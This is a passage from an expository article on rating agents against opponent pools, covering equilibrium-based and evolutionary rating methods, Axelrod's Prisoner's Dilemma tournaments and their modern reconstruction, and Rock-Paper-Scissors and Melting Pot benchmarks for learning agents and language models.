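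*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) extends the idea to these games, but an agent that the equilibrium never uses can have no defined rating. Choosing the equilibrium with the most even spread, as Nash averaging does, is also no longer enough to cancel out the effect of copies. Liu, Gemp and colleagues explain why in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). If a player can choose A or any of nine copies of B, the most even spread puts 90 per cent of the weight on B, so the copies change where the search for an equilibrium starts. The paper proposes a measure of evenness that counts similar strategies as one.

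They tested their equilibrium ranking on 17 language models and 500 prompts, treating the prompts as opponents. They then added copies of prompts on which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its first place is weak evidence of quality. The comparison between the two rating methods is more reliable, because both used the same judgements.

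### Evolutionary weights and α-Rank

Another approach is to let the weights evolve. Under the replicator equation, the standard model of this kind, each strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. An evaluator can start from equal shares, run the equation forward and use the resulting shares as weights. This works with any payoffs, including those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

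The outcome can depend on the starting shares. If a population contains only Tit for Tat and Always Defect and matches last ten rounds, Tit for Tat takes over if it starts above one seventeenth of the population and dies out if it starts below. One Tit for Tat player is therefore enough for the strategy to take over from 15 defectors, but not from 17. Adding copies of a strategy can change the outcome if each entrant starts with an equal share, but not if the copies divide one share between them. In cyclic games, the shares may never settle.

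Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, avoid the dependence on starting shares by adding rare mutations. In the simplest version of their method, everyone in a population of m players uses the same strategy until one player switches to another at random. Players then tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and the parameter α sets how strongly. The mutant strategy eventually takes over or dies out. If it earns Δ more points than the existing strategy, its chance of taking over is

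ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if the two earn the same. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant with a one-point advantage takes over about 10 per cent of the time, one with no advantage 2 per cent, and one with a one-point disadvantage less than 0.1 per cent. The chances for all pairs of strategies determine how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. That share of time is the strategy's score. Because α affects the result, Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising it until the ranking stops changing.

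α-Rank works for any payoffs and any number of players, and the evaluator does not have to choose an equilibrium. But copies change its scores. In the cycle of A, B and C, the population spends a third of its time with each. After a second C enters, strong selection (a large α) gives B 40 per cent of the time, and A and each copy of C 20 per cent. A population of A players now has two possible mutants that can replace it, and B can replace both of them. The copy therefore lifts B to the top, just as it did in the simple average.

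### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced what they describe as the first rating method for games with any payoffs and any number of players in which adding copies of a strategy doesn't change the ratings. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which we can picture as a mediator drawing a combination of strategies at random and assigning one to each player. The probabilities behind the draw form an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw.

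A strategy's rating is the average gain from committing to it, which is zero or negative at an equilibrium. Since there may be many equilibria, the method looks for the one that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the strategies that set this limit and repeats the procedure for the others.

For Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Always Defect in long matches, the mediator gives both players Tit for Tat a third of the time. Otherwise, it gives one player Always Cooperate and the other Always Defect, and each player gets each role equally often. A player who follows the mediator averages 8/3 points a round. Committing to Tit for Tat or Always Defect would earn 7/3, and committing to Always Cooperate would earn 2. Subtracting 8/3 gives ratings of −1/3 for Tit for Tat and Always Defect and −2/3 for Always Cooperate. The tie fits the rule that the order of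 Tit for Tat and Always Defect depends on whether a exceeds t, since each player meets all three strategies equally often.

The table compares the methods on these three strategies in long matches, before and after a second copy of Always Cooperate enters. Every entrant starts with an equal share in the evolutionary calculations, and the α-Rank figures are for one population of 50 with strong selection.

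| Method | One of each strategy | With a second Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (points) | Tit for Tat 2.33, Always Defect 2.33, Always Cooperate 2.00 | Always Defect 3.00, Tit for Tat 2.50, Always Cooperate 2.25 |
| Nash averaging on point differences | Tit for Tat 0, Always Defect 0, Always Cooperate −2.5 | No change |
| Evolutionary shares | Tit for Tat 77%, Always Cooperate 23%, Always Defect 0% | Tit for Tat 83%, Always Cooperate 17% in total, Always Defect 0% |
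| α-Rank | Always Defect 66%, Tit for Tat 33%, Always Cooperate 1% | Always Defect 74%, Tit for Tat 25%, Always Cooperate 1% in total |
| Deviation ratings | Tit for Tat −1/3, Always Defect −1/3, Always Cooperate −2/3 | No change |

Always Defect ranks first under single-population α-Rank because the method compares only what two strategies earn against each other. Tit for Tat and Always Defect each earn 1 point in their match, so neither has an advantage, and what Tit for Tat players earn among themselves does not count. The replicator equation includes those earnings, and the defectors die out. Under that equation, adding a second copy of Always Cooperate lowers the final share of unconditional cooperators, because defectors have more of them to exploit before Tit for Tat takes over. In α-Rank's general version, which has a separate population for each player, Always Defect and Tit for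 Tat tie when selection is strong and populations are large.

Adding copies of a strategy doesn't change deviation ratings, but the ratings still depend on which strategies are in the pool. Without Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat would rate 0 and Always Defect −2. Marris and colleagues found a similar pattern in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Changing how often each style of play appeared in the pool could make an equal-weight average favour rock, paper or scissors, while the deviation ratings stayed equal. Leaving out the strategies that mostly played scissors did change the deviation ratings.

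The choice of weights also affects rankings of real agents. Marris and colleagues rated 20 players, one of them human, on Atari video games. The human came 18th when every game had equal weight and 7th under deviation ratings, which gave more weight to hard games that at least some players could handle.

### Whether the weights should match real use

An equilibrium-weighted pool may not resemble the opponents an agent will meet once it is in use. Suppose 80 per cent of those opponents always cooperate and the rest play Tit for Tat. In long matches, Always Defect would score 4.2 points a round and Tit for Tat 3, yet their deviation ratings are equal. Anyone using the ratings to judge whether exploitation raises an agent's score in that setting would reach the wrong conclusion.

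Ignoring copies can also discard information. Ten copies of an opponent may be an accident of who entered, or they may reflect how common that opponent is, and a reader cannot tell which from the table of results. Lanctot and colleagues object that if copies of a task make no difference, an evaluator cannot give important tasks more weight. They add that Nash averaging can leave agents judged on only a few tasks and is highly sensitive to which agents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

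Defenders of equilibrium weights can reply that equal weights need not match real use either, since they reflect only who happened to enter. Marris and colleagues argue that if scissors is easy to beat, fewer players will choose it, so beating scissors should count for less. They make a similar point about Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by having users compare their answers. The people who submit prompts there may not represent the models' wider users.

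This reply works against equal weights but not against weights based on evidence of how common each type of opponent will be in use. Evaluators who roughly know those shares can use them as weights, and copies do no harm as long as they split their type's share. Equilibrium weights are more useful when nobody knows the shares or when someone might flood the pool with copies. They keep copies from changing the ranking but do not estimate which opponents an agent will meet.

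Evaluators who don't know the exact shares can still report the conditions under which a ranking holds. In long matches, Tit for Tat beats Always Defect in every pool where t exceeds a, so a rough idea of which type is more common is enough. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) takes a related approach, replacing a single table of preferences between AI models with a set of plausible tables and looking for a mix of models that does well across all of them. Widening the set can weaken the guarantee on how well the mix does.

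The same paper addresses imperfect copies, which matter because developers can easily crowd a leaderboard with minor variants of one model. Its method preserves the original models' weights when the added variants never do better than the model they resemble. Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only for exact copies, but in their tests with inexact copies the rankings changed only gradually.

Weights can also vary with the situation. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate equilibrium for each context and tests the method on language models and driving agents. The driving experiment covered five agents in 256 configurations with different reward models. In a repeated game, an evaluator could use different weights for different match lengths or payoffs, but would still have to decide which settings matter.

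Lanctot and colleagues prefer to rank the agents separately on each task, or against each opponent in a repeated game, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. Under some rules, adding copies of an agent doesn't change the result, and the evaluator can still decide how much each task counts. Voting also avoids comparing scores measured on different scales. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) brings this advantage to equilibrium methods by replacing Atari scores with four grades.

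The disadvantage is that rankings do not reflect the size of a difference. In ten-round matches against a pool of 20 per cent Always Cooperate, 45 per cent Tit for Tat and 35 per cent Always Defect, Tit for Tat averages 2.27 points a round and Always Defect 1.98. If each opponent votes for whichever of the two scores more against it, Always Defect wins by 55 per cent to 45. Most of its votes come from the defectors, against which it scores only 0.1 points a round more than Tit for Tat.

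## Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments between programs

In a tournament between programs, the entrants are the opponent pool, and each has equal weight. Each program plays every other program and usually a copy of itself, and the average score decides the ranking.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod recruited the entrants to his first tournament mainly from experts in game theory (Axelrod 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). They submitted 14 programs, and he added one called Random. Each match lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance, and the payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Each program would earn 600 points in a match if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first with an average of about 504 points, and Random came last with 276.

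The top eight programs in the first tournament were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect. He published an analysis of the results and invited entries for a second tournament. According to *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), the new entrants could use the lessons of the first round when designing their programs. They did not know how long matches would last. 62 programs and Random took part, and Tit for Tat won again.

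Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to five properties. It was nice, retaliated, forgave, did not try to outscore its opponent, and was simple enough for opponents to understand. He offered these as general advice, but his evidence came from two particular groups of opponents. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, note that many second-round programs would have beaten Tit for Tat in the first tournament.

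### Two opponents that decided the first tournament

Axelrod noticed that two lower-ranked programs, which he called kingmakers, had largely determined the order of the nice programs. One was Leslie Downing's, which estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves and defected if the opponent seemed unresponsive. The other was Jim Graaskamp's. Tit for Tat scored 597 points against each of them, close to the 600 for full cooperation, while most of the other nice programs scored between 150 and 450.

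*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every match, so we can work out what would have happened without the kingmakers. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, is not the Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) The table gives average points per match for four of the nice programs.

| Program | Full field | Without Downing | Without Graaskamp | Without both |
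|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504.5 | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 493.3 | 514.1 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 509.3 | 489.6 | 515.2 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 497.6 | 489.1 | 511.3 |

Tit for Tat loses first place if either of the two kingmakers, Downing and Graaskamp, is removed. Nydegger's program wins without Downing, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's wins without Graaskamp. If both are removed, Tit for Tat has the lowest score of the eight nice programs.

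Nobody can rerun Axelrod's first tournament exactly, because the code is lost. The Axelrod library's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* uses programs that volunteers rewrote from the published descriptions, and Tit for Tat usually does not win. This is weak evidence against the original result, since the rewritten programs may differ from the originals.

### Reconstructing the second tournament

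The entries to the second tournament survive as Fortran code. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made the minimum changes needed to run the code with modern software and connected it to the Axelrod Python library, an open collection of strategies. At each turn, the library passes the state of the match to the original program, which returns its move. Because the researchers ran the original code, they did not have to interpret incomplete descriptions of the strategies.

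They did have to infer one detail of the design. Axelrod drew five match lengths at random before the tournament and used the same five for every pair, but his paper lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. The average it gives, 151, implies that the fifth was 156.

Axelrod ran his tournament once, but Knight and colleagues ran theirs 25,000 times because some programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program k42r won about 31 per cent. Their average scores were close, at 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. k42r came third in Axelrod's tournament, but it could easily have won with different random numbers.

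Most of the time, k42r plays much like Tit for Tat. It also has ways to escape from runs of mutual defection and from the alternating retaliation that can trap two copies of Tit for Tat. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very hostile.

The rest of the ranking was fairly similar. Forty of the 63 programs changed position, mostly by one to three places. The largest change near the top was to Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that its code did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches. The uncorrected program could therefore overestimate a new opponent's cooperation by including moves from earlier opponents, so its behaviour would depend on the order of its matches. They corrected the error, but do not know whether it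 affected Axelrod's result.

The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. According to Knight and colleagues, this was because many entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, so they wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with programs like it.

Tit for Tat cooperated 92 per cent of the time. Because it copies its opponents, they cooperated with it at roughly the same rate, well above the 75 per cent average for the field. The first result had helped to select opponents that suited Tit for Tat, so the second win was not an independent confirmation of the first.

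### Adding entrants to the field

Knight and colleagues also asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. The library contained 209 strategies that were not in his tournament. They ran one large tournament with all 272 strategies, repeating each match length 250 times, and used the recorded matches to calculate the results of all 78,760,605 fields that could be made by adding one to four of these newcomers to Axelrod's entries. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the combined wins of Axelrod's entries from the total.

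| Newcomers | Number of fields | Tit for Tat wins | k42r wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

The 85 per cent is the share of fields that Tit for Tat won (177 out of 209), with one winner for each field after many repetitions. Knight and colleagues describe this as an increase in Tit for Tat's chance of winning, but it is not comparable with the 63 per cent from the reconstruction, which is a share of single runs. Tit for Tat also wins the original field when scores are averaged over many runs, so on the same measure, adding a newcomer made its victory less certain.

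In the fields with one newcomer, 32 of the 209 strategies made Tit for Tat lose first place. If Tit for Tat lost whenever at least one of those 32 was present and won otherwise, it would win 72 per cent of fields with two newcomers and 61 per cent of fields with three, which roughly matches the results.

The same rule predicts 51 per cent for four newcomers, far below the reported 75 per cent. Knight and colleagues do not explain the rebound. A program's total is the sum of its scores against each opponent, so a fourth newcomer can offset the effect of the others, but the first three results suggest that this rarely happens. The calculation may contain an error. The discrepancy matters for the claim that Tit for Tat is hard to displace, because 98 per cent of the 78.8 million fields have four newcomers.

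Even without that figure, Tit for Tat won most of the fields with up to three newcomers. But at least 63 of the 66 programs in each of those fields came from Axelrod's tournament, so this is evidence only about small changes to one pool.

### Noise and more varied opponents

Larger changes have a much bigger effect. Knight and colleagues first added noise, a 1 per cent chance that a program's chosen move would be switched to the opposite one. In a match of average length, the two players make about three such mistakes in total. A single mistake is enough to start a cycle of retaliation between two copies of Tit for Tat.

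In Axelrod's field, noise reduced average cooperation from 75 to 65 per cent and changed the ranking. The new winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than average, and Tit for Tat 70 per cent. The program k42r came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise.

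The next field added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament. They were interested in zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had described that year. These are memory-one strategies that enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Some use this to take more than an equal share, and others are generous.

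ZD-GTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy, narrowly won in the combined field with 2.834 points a round, followed by k42r (2.825), Generous Tit for Tat (2.819) and Tit for Tat (2.812). The other zero-determinant strategies were spread through the ranking. The field was still cooperative, with a cooperation rate of about 73 per cent. Tit for Tat cooperated 89 per cent of the time in this field but only 73 per cent in Stewart and Plotkin's own tournament, although its rule was the same in both.

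Finally, Knight and colleagues entered all 272 strategies together, without noise and then with noise at two levels. The table compares the results.

| Field | Tit for Tat's rank | Highest-ranked of Axelrod's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 63 programs | 1st | Tit for Tat, 1st |
| With Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | 4th | k42r, 2nd |
| All 272 strategies | Below 16th | k42r, 16th |
| All 272, with 1% noise | 70th | k65r, 5th |
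| All 272, with 5% noise | 69th | k80r, 3rd |

Axelrod had ranked k65r 47th and k80r 36th, but both were among the best of 272 strategies once the opponents were more varied and moves could go wrong. An evaluator who had discarded the lower half of Axelrod's ranking would have excluded both strategies.

Average cooperation in the 272-strategy field without noise was 63 per cent. The leading strategies cooperated with each other and exploited weaker ones. Knight and colleagues argue that the success of these strategies fits the advice in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* better than Axelrod's. Under that advice, a strategy can be clever and a little envious, and should adjust to how cooperative the field is. In common with Axelrod's advice, it should also reciprocate, and be nice when there is no noise.

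### Predicting scores from five opponents

Large tournaments take a lot of computation, so it would be useful if a few opponents could stand in for the whole field. Axelrod found five that did this well in his second tournament. He used linear regression to predict each program's average score from its scores against these five, which he called representative strategies:

Average score = 0.795 + 0.202 × S₆ + 0.198 × Reversed State Transition + 0.110 × Ruler + 0.072 × Tester + 0.086 × Tranquilizer

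Each name stands for a program's points per round against that opponent. A program that earned 3 points a round against all five would have a predicted average of 2.80. If it earned only 1 point a round against S₆ and still earned 3 against the other four, the prediction would fall to 2.40. Each opponent makes up one sixty-third of the field, so S₆'s coefficient of 0.202 gives it about the weight of 13 opponents.

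Some of the five were good at revealing differences between programs. Tester defects in the first round to test whether its opponent retaliates. Tranquilizer builds up cooperation before defecting occasionally.

The equation accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in average scores (R² = 0.979). Knight and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.957 with their reproduced results. They tried different numbers of predictors and found little improvement beyond five.

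This is good evidence that the relationship did not arise by chance in Axelrod's single run. It does not show whether the same five opponents would predict scores in a tournament between different programs, because the reproduction used the same 63. Axelrod also chose the five after seeing the results, from about seven million possible sets.

The equation cannot carry over unchanged to the larger tournaments. A program's expected scores against the five do not depend on who else enters, so the equation predicts the same average in every field. But k42r averaged 2.861 points in Axelrod's field, 2.825 with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies and 2.735 in the field of 272. Tit for Tat was also ahead of k42r in the first field and behind it in the other two, whereas an equation with fixed coefficients predicts the same order in all three.

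An evaluator might be able to keep the five opponents and estimate new coefficients for each field, but this requires calculating the average scores of many programs in the new field, which the shortcut was meant to avoid. A small set of opponents is more useful for repeatedly testing new programs against an unchanging field.

### Whether trained strategies are the best

Machine training produced 11 of the top 16 strategies in the field of 272. In the library's own tournament, which did not include Axelrod's original programs, trained strategies took the first ten places. Their designers had chosen a general form, such as a lookup table or a small neural network, and used an algorithm to search for the version that scored best. These results do not by themselves show that training produces better strategies than people can write.

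However, the trained strategies faced familiar opponents. Harper and colleagues, who introduced them in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained them to score well against more than 170 opponents from the same library. Winning among these opponents shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence of how the strategies would do against others.

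Adding Axelrod's programs to the library gives a partial test, though they made up less than a quarter of the combined field. EvolvedLookerUp, a trained lookup table, stayed first. But Omega TFT, a hand-written variant of Tit for Tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation, rose from 12th to third.

The fields with one newcomer provide a better test, because nearly all the opponents came from Axelrod's tournament. None of the 209 newcomers finished first, including the trained strategies, which had dominated the field they trained for. The winner was always one of the programs people had written around 1980, usually Tit for Tat. A trained strategy may still have come a close second. The opponents also may not have been entirely new to the trained strategies, because the library included Python versions of some of Axelrod's programs.

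The size of the training pool also matters. Axelrod later used a genetic algorithm to evolve his own strategies, but *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) notes that he worked from a base set of only 12. A pool of 170 covers many more styles of play, which may explain why the newer strategies did so well when Axelrod's programs joined the field. To find out how well the newer strategies generalise, researchers would have to train them on part of the library and test them on opponents held back from training.

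### Disputes over format, wins and payoffs

Critics questioned Axelrod's conclusions long before the reconstruction. Rapoport and colleagues cite cautions from Douglas Hofstadter in 1983 and Andrew Colman in 1995, as well as several later tournaments that Tit for Tat did not win. They themselves argue that Tit for Tat's success depended on the choice of tournament format, measure of success and payoffs.

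To test the format, the 15 programs of the first tournament were divided into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going through to a final. This was repeated for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for Tat reached the final in 42 per cent of these tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11 per cent of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25 per cent.

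A group stage changes the opponent pool, because the finalists are mostly nice programs and the kingmakers rarely reach the final. The scores also suggest that the two most successful programs gained their advantage by using the known match length. The Axelrod library's versions of both defect in the last two rounds. Against Tit for Tat, this earns them 600 points to its 595, the same scores as in the original results. Nice programs otherwise nearly always earned 600 points from each other, so a difference of a few points could decide a final. The second tournament removed this advantage by hiding the length of matches.

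One of Axelrod's main findings, that nice programs do well, also held in the two-stage tournaments. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of them. The evidence for being nice was therefore much stronger than the evidence for Tit for Tat in particular.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many matches they won. Tit for Tat came last, with no wins. Johann Joss's program, which was 12th on points, came first with 12 wins. (The text of the paper puts Scott Feld's program first, but the match scores show that it was Joss's.) The two rankings were not meaningfully correlated. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45.

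This does not show that Axelrod used the wrong measure, because his rules told entrants to maximise their points, and a player can win a Prisoner's Dilemma match with a very poor score. Rapoport and colleagues respond that most of the programs seem to have been built to win individual matches. If they are right, the tournament partly measured how well each entrant had understood the task.

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues base their argument about payoffs mainly on other people's work. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had found that people's cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 per cent across seven versions of the game with different payoffs. In Tobias Kretz's computer tournaments, different payoffs produced different winners. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues suspect that Tit for Tat would lose Axelrod's tournament if the payoffs made a single defection damaging enough, but they did not run that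 version of the tournament.

### Entries that recognised their team-mates

The 2004 tournament allowed competitors to submit several programs, and a team from the University of Southampton entered about 60. Their programs opened with a set sequence of moves so that they could recognise each other. When two of them met, one then cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. They defected against outsiders to keep rivals' scores down. The team took the top three places, while many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

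A simplified example shows how much this depends on the size of the team. Suppose every program outside the team plays Tit for Tat, matches are long, and a share s of the field sacrifices its own score for one chosen program. That program earns 5 points a round from its team-mates and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 4s. Tit for Tat earns 3 points against its own kind and 1 against the team, an average of 3 − 2s. The chosen program wins only if s is greater than one third. The Southampton team made up about 27 per cent of the field, so it would have lost under these conditions. A smaller share would be enough against outsiders that cooperated less successfully with each other.

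The team's entries broke no rule, and the team found a better response to the tournament as it stood than anyone else did. But the winning score does not measure how well one program plays against independent opponents, because the winning program would have had nobody to exploit without its team's other entries.

The organisers held a contest in 2005 that allowed only one entry per competitor. This rule prevents one team from entering many programs, but separate competitors can still agree on a code in advance. Rating methods that ignore copies would help only if the sacrificial programs were identical, which a team could easily avoid. A more direct check is to recalculate the ranking without each competitor's other entries and see whether that competitor's best program still does well.

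## Learning agents tested against fixed populations

Researchers have tested trained agents against opponents held back from training, both in repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors and in larger games with many players.

### Why Rock-Paper-Scissors is a sharp test

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player that chooses uniformly at random wins, loses and draws equally often on average, whatever its opponent does. Its expected score is therefore zero, and so is its opponent's. Against a pool of such players, an excellent program would have the same expected score as one that always plays rock.

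An opponent can exploit any departure from uniform randomness. A program called R226Bot plays rock 20 per cent of the time, paper 20 per cent and scissors 60 per cent. An agent that always plays rock against it wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 20 per cent, earning an average of 400 points over 1,000 rounds. An agent that doesn't know R226Bot's rule can earn most of these points by noticing the pattern and reacting to it.

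But reacting predictably is also a weakness. CopyBot always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one, so its moves depend on its opponent's as completely as Tit for Tat's do. After an opponent plays rock, CopyBot plays paper, which loses to scissors. An opponent that knows the rule can therefore win every round after the first. This weakness lowers an agent's score only if the pool contains an opponent that exploits it.

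### Average return and exploitability

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool of 43 programs from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Of these, 25 are competition entries and 18 are seed programs, some of them deliberately weak. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, so scores range from −1,000 to 1,000.

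The benchmark has two measures. The population return is an agent's average score per match when every program has equal weight. The within-population exploitability is the most that any one program wins from the agent on average. The aggregate score is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

The table shows six of the programs, with their ranks among the 43 in brackets. For exploitability, first place goes to the lowest figure.

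| Program | Return | Exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 (1st) | 3.6 (2nd) | 284.5 (1st) |
| PhasenBott | 232.2 (3rd) | 111.7 (17th) | 120.5 (7th) |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 (8th) | 529.8 (35th) | −357.4 (29th) |
| Shofar | 152.0 (11th) | 16.9 (4th) | 135.1 (5th) |
| RandBot (uniformly random) | 0.2 (27th) | 1.2 (1st) | −1.0 (17th) |
| CopyBot | −475.3 (40th) | 997.0 (39th) | −1,472.3 (40th) |

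PhasenBott earns 80 more points per match than Shofar, but Shofar has the higher aggregate score because no program beats Shofar by much. RussRocker4 is among the best at exploiting other programs, yet it ranks below RandBot, which ignores its opponent, because one program beats RussRocker4 by about 530 points per match. This order depends on weighting return and exploitability equally. RussRocker4 would rank above RandBot if exploitability counted for less than about a third as much as return. Lanctot and colleagues accept that other settings may call for different weights.

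Adding one opponent to the pool can change an agent's return by at most about 45 points, because that opponent makes up only one forty-fourth of the enlarged pool. The same addition could raise the agent's exploitability from near zero to 1,000.

### How learning agents scored

Lanctot and colleagues tested several kinds of learning agent. Some used reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The table compares a selection of these agents with the best program.

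| Agent | Preparation | Return | Exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Written by hand | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| PopRL | Trained against the 43 programs and a similar learner | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | No training on the game | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser | None; learns during the match | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| IMPALA | Trained against a similar learner | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
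| Q-learning, ten-round memory | Trained against a similar learner | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| DQN | Trained against a similar learner | −194.5 | 693.1 | −887.6 |

(The paper gives Q-learning's aggregate score as +8.1, which looks like a sign error, since −0.5 minus 8.6 is −9.1.)

IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a neural network, earned almost nothing from the pool after training only against another IMPALA agent. When it trained against the 43 programs instead, its return rose to about 220. PopRL builds on this version. It learns to identify its opponent, and it sometimes plays another PopRL agent to reduce the risk of becoming exploitable.

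The regret minimiser tracks how well several simple rules, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one, would have done so far in the match. It then favours the rules that would have done best. Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, received the record of play and predicted the opponent's next move. The agent then played whatever would beat the prediction.

Return alone would have hidden most of the difference between the larger Chinchilla models. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions had almost equal returns, 198.6 and 201.0, but the smaller lost 165 points a match to its most damaging opponent, while the larger lost only 46.

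The larger model also earned 57 per cent of its total return from five weak opponents among the 43 programs, each of which lost more than 900 points a match to it. Without those five, its average would fall from 201 to 99. The smallest Chinchilla model, with 400 million parameters, beat four of the five almost as heavily, and its average would fall from 110 to about 5 without the five. The easy opponents therefore made the small model look about half as good as the large one, although it barely broke even against the rest of the pool.

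PopRL ranks just below IocaineBot, the second-best program, but this order is uncertain. IocaineBot's aggregate score of 250.0 is only 3 points higher, and noise could account for the whole gap. Nobody can exploit a uniformly random player, yet such a player had a measured exploitability of 9.3 in the tests of learning agents, because exploitability is measured as the largest of 43 noisy averages. In the tests of the programs, which used 1,000 matches per pair, RandBot's measured exploitability was only 1.2.

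### Opponents held back from training

PopRL's score comes from playing opponents it had trained against. To measure generalisation, Lanctot and colleagues trained IMPALA on 33 of the programs, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this for 50 splits. It scored 120 to 130 points a match against the unfamiliar programs, compared with about 220 when it trained and played against the whole pool. Also training IMPALA to identify its opponent added roughly 11 to 16 points.

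The ranking of the methods depends on whether IMPALA had met the opposing programs in training. It scored higher than Chinchilla 70B and the regret minimiser against programs it had trained against, but lower than both against unfamiliar ones. The other two agents had not trained against any of the programs. A ranking that ignores this difference combines two tests, one of play against familiar opponents and one of play against new ones.

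Even the 120 to 130 points may overestimate performance against new opponents, because the held-out programs came from the same competitions as the training programs. Some pairs look like near-copies. Markov5 and MarkovBails, for example, both have a return of 111.2, and their exploitabilities are 18.7 and 17.6. When a random split holds out one member of such a pair, the other is in the training set 79 per cent of the time, since 33 of the 42 other programs are used for training. Holding out whole families of similar programs would be a stricter test.

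Results against a fixed population can be used to estimate an agent's average score against new opponents of a similar kind, but they are much less informative about the worst case. PiBot plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi. No program in the pool took more than 81 points a match from it, but an opponent that knew the sequence would take all 1,000. The Chinchilla agent is vulnerable in the same way because it always plays the move that beats its most likely prediction. Anyone with a copy of the model and its prompt could work out each move in advance, so its true exploitability is also 1,000, far above the measured 45.8.

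Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program to look for weaknesses that the pool had not exposed. The largest average loss they found was 420 points, compared with 316 within the pool. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. Although a high figure proves that an agent has a weakness, an agent with a low figure may still have one that no opponent in the pool could exploit.

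### Melting Pot: majorities and minorities

In games with more than two players, an agent's results depend on how many of the others resemble it. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, using 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents could train in a game without limit, but never with the background population, the separately trained players that joined them in the test. The main score was the average reward of the agents under test, called the focal population.

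In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. This can greatly change an agent's score, even if its rule and the type of outsider stay the same. Suppose eight players each play long Prisoner's Dilemma matches against all the others, at the payoffs used earlier. Seven Tit for Tat players with one unconditional defector each average 2.71 points a round, while one Tit for Tat player among seven defectors averages 1 point. The residents score higher because most of their matches are against other Tit for Tat players.

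A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of a single focal agent. It shows what would happen if everyone behaved the same way, and it reveals agents that rely on others to do a particular job.

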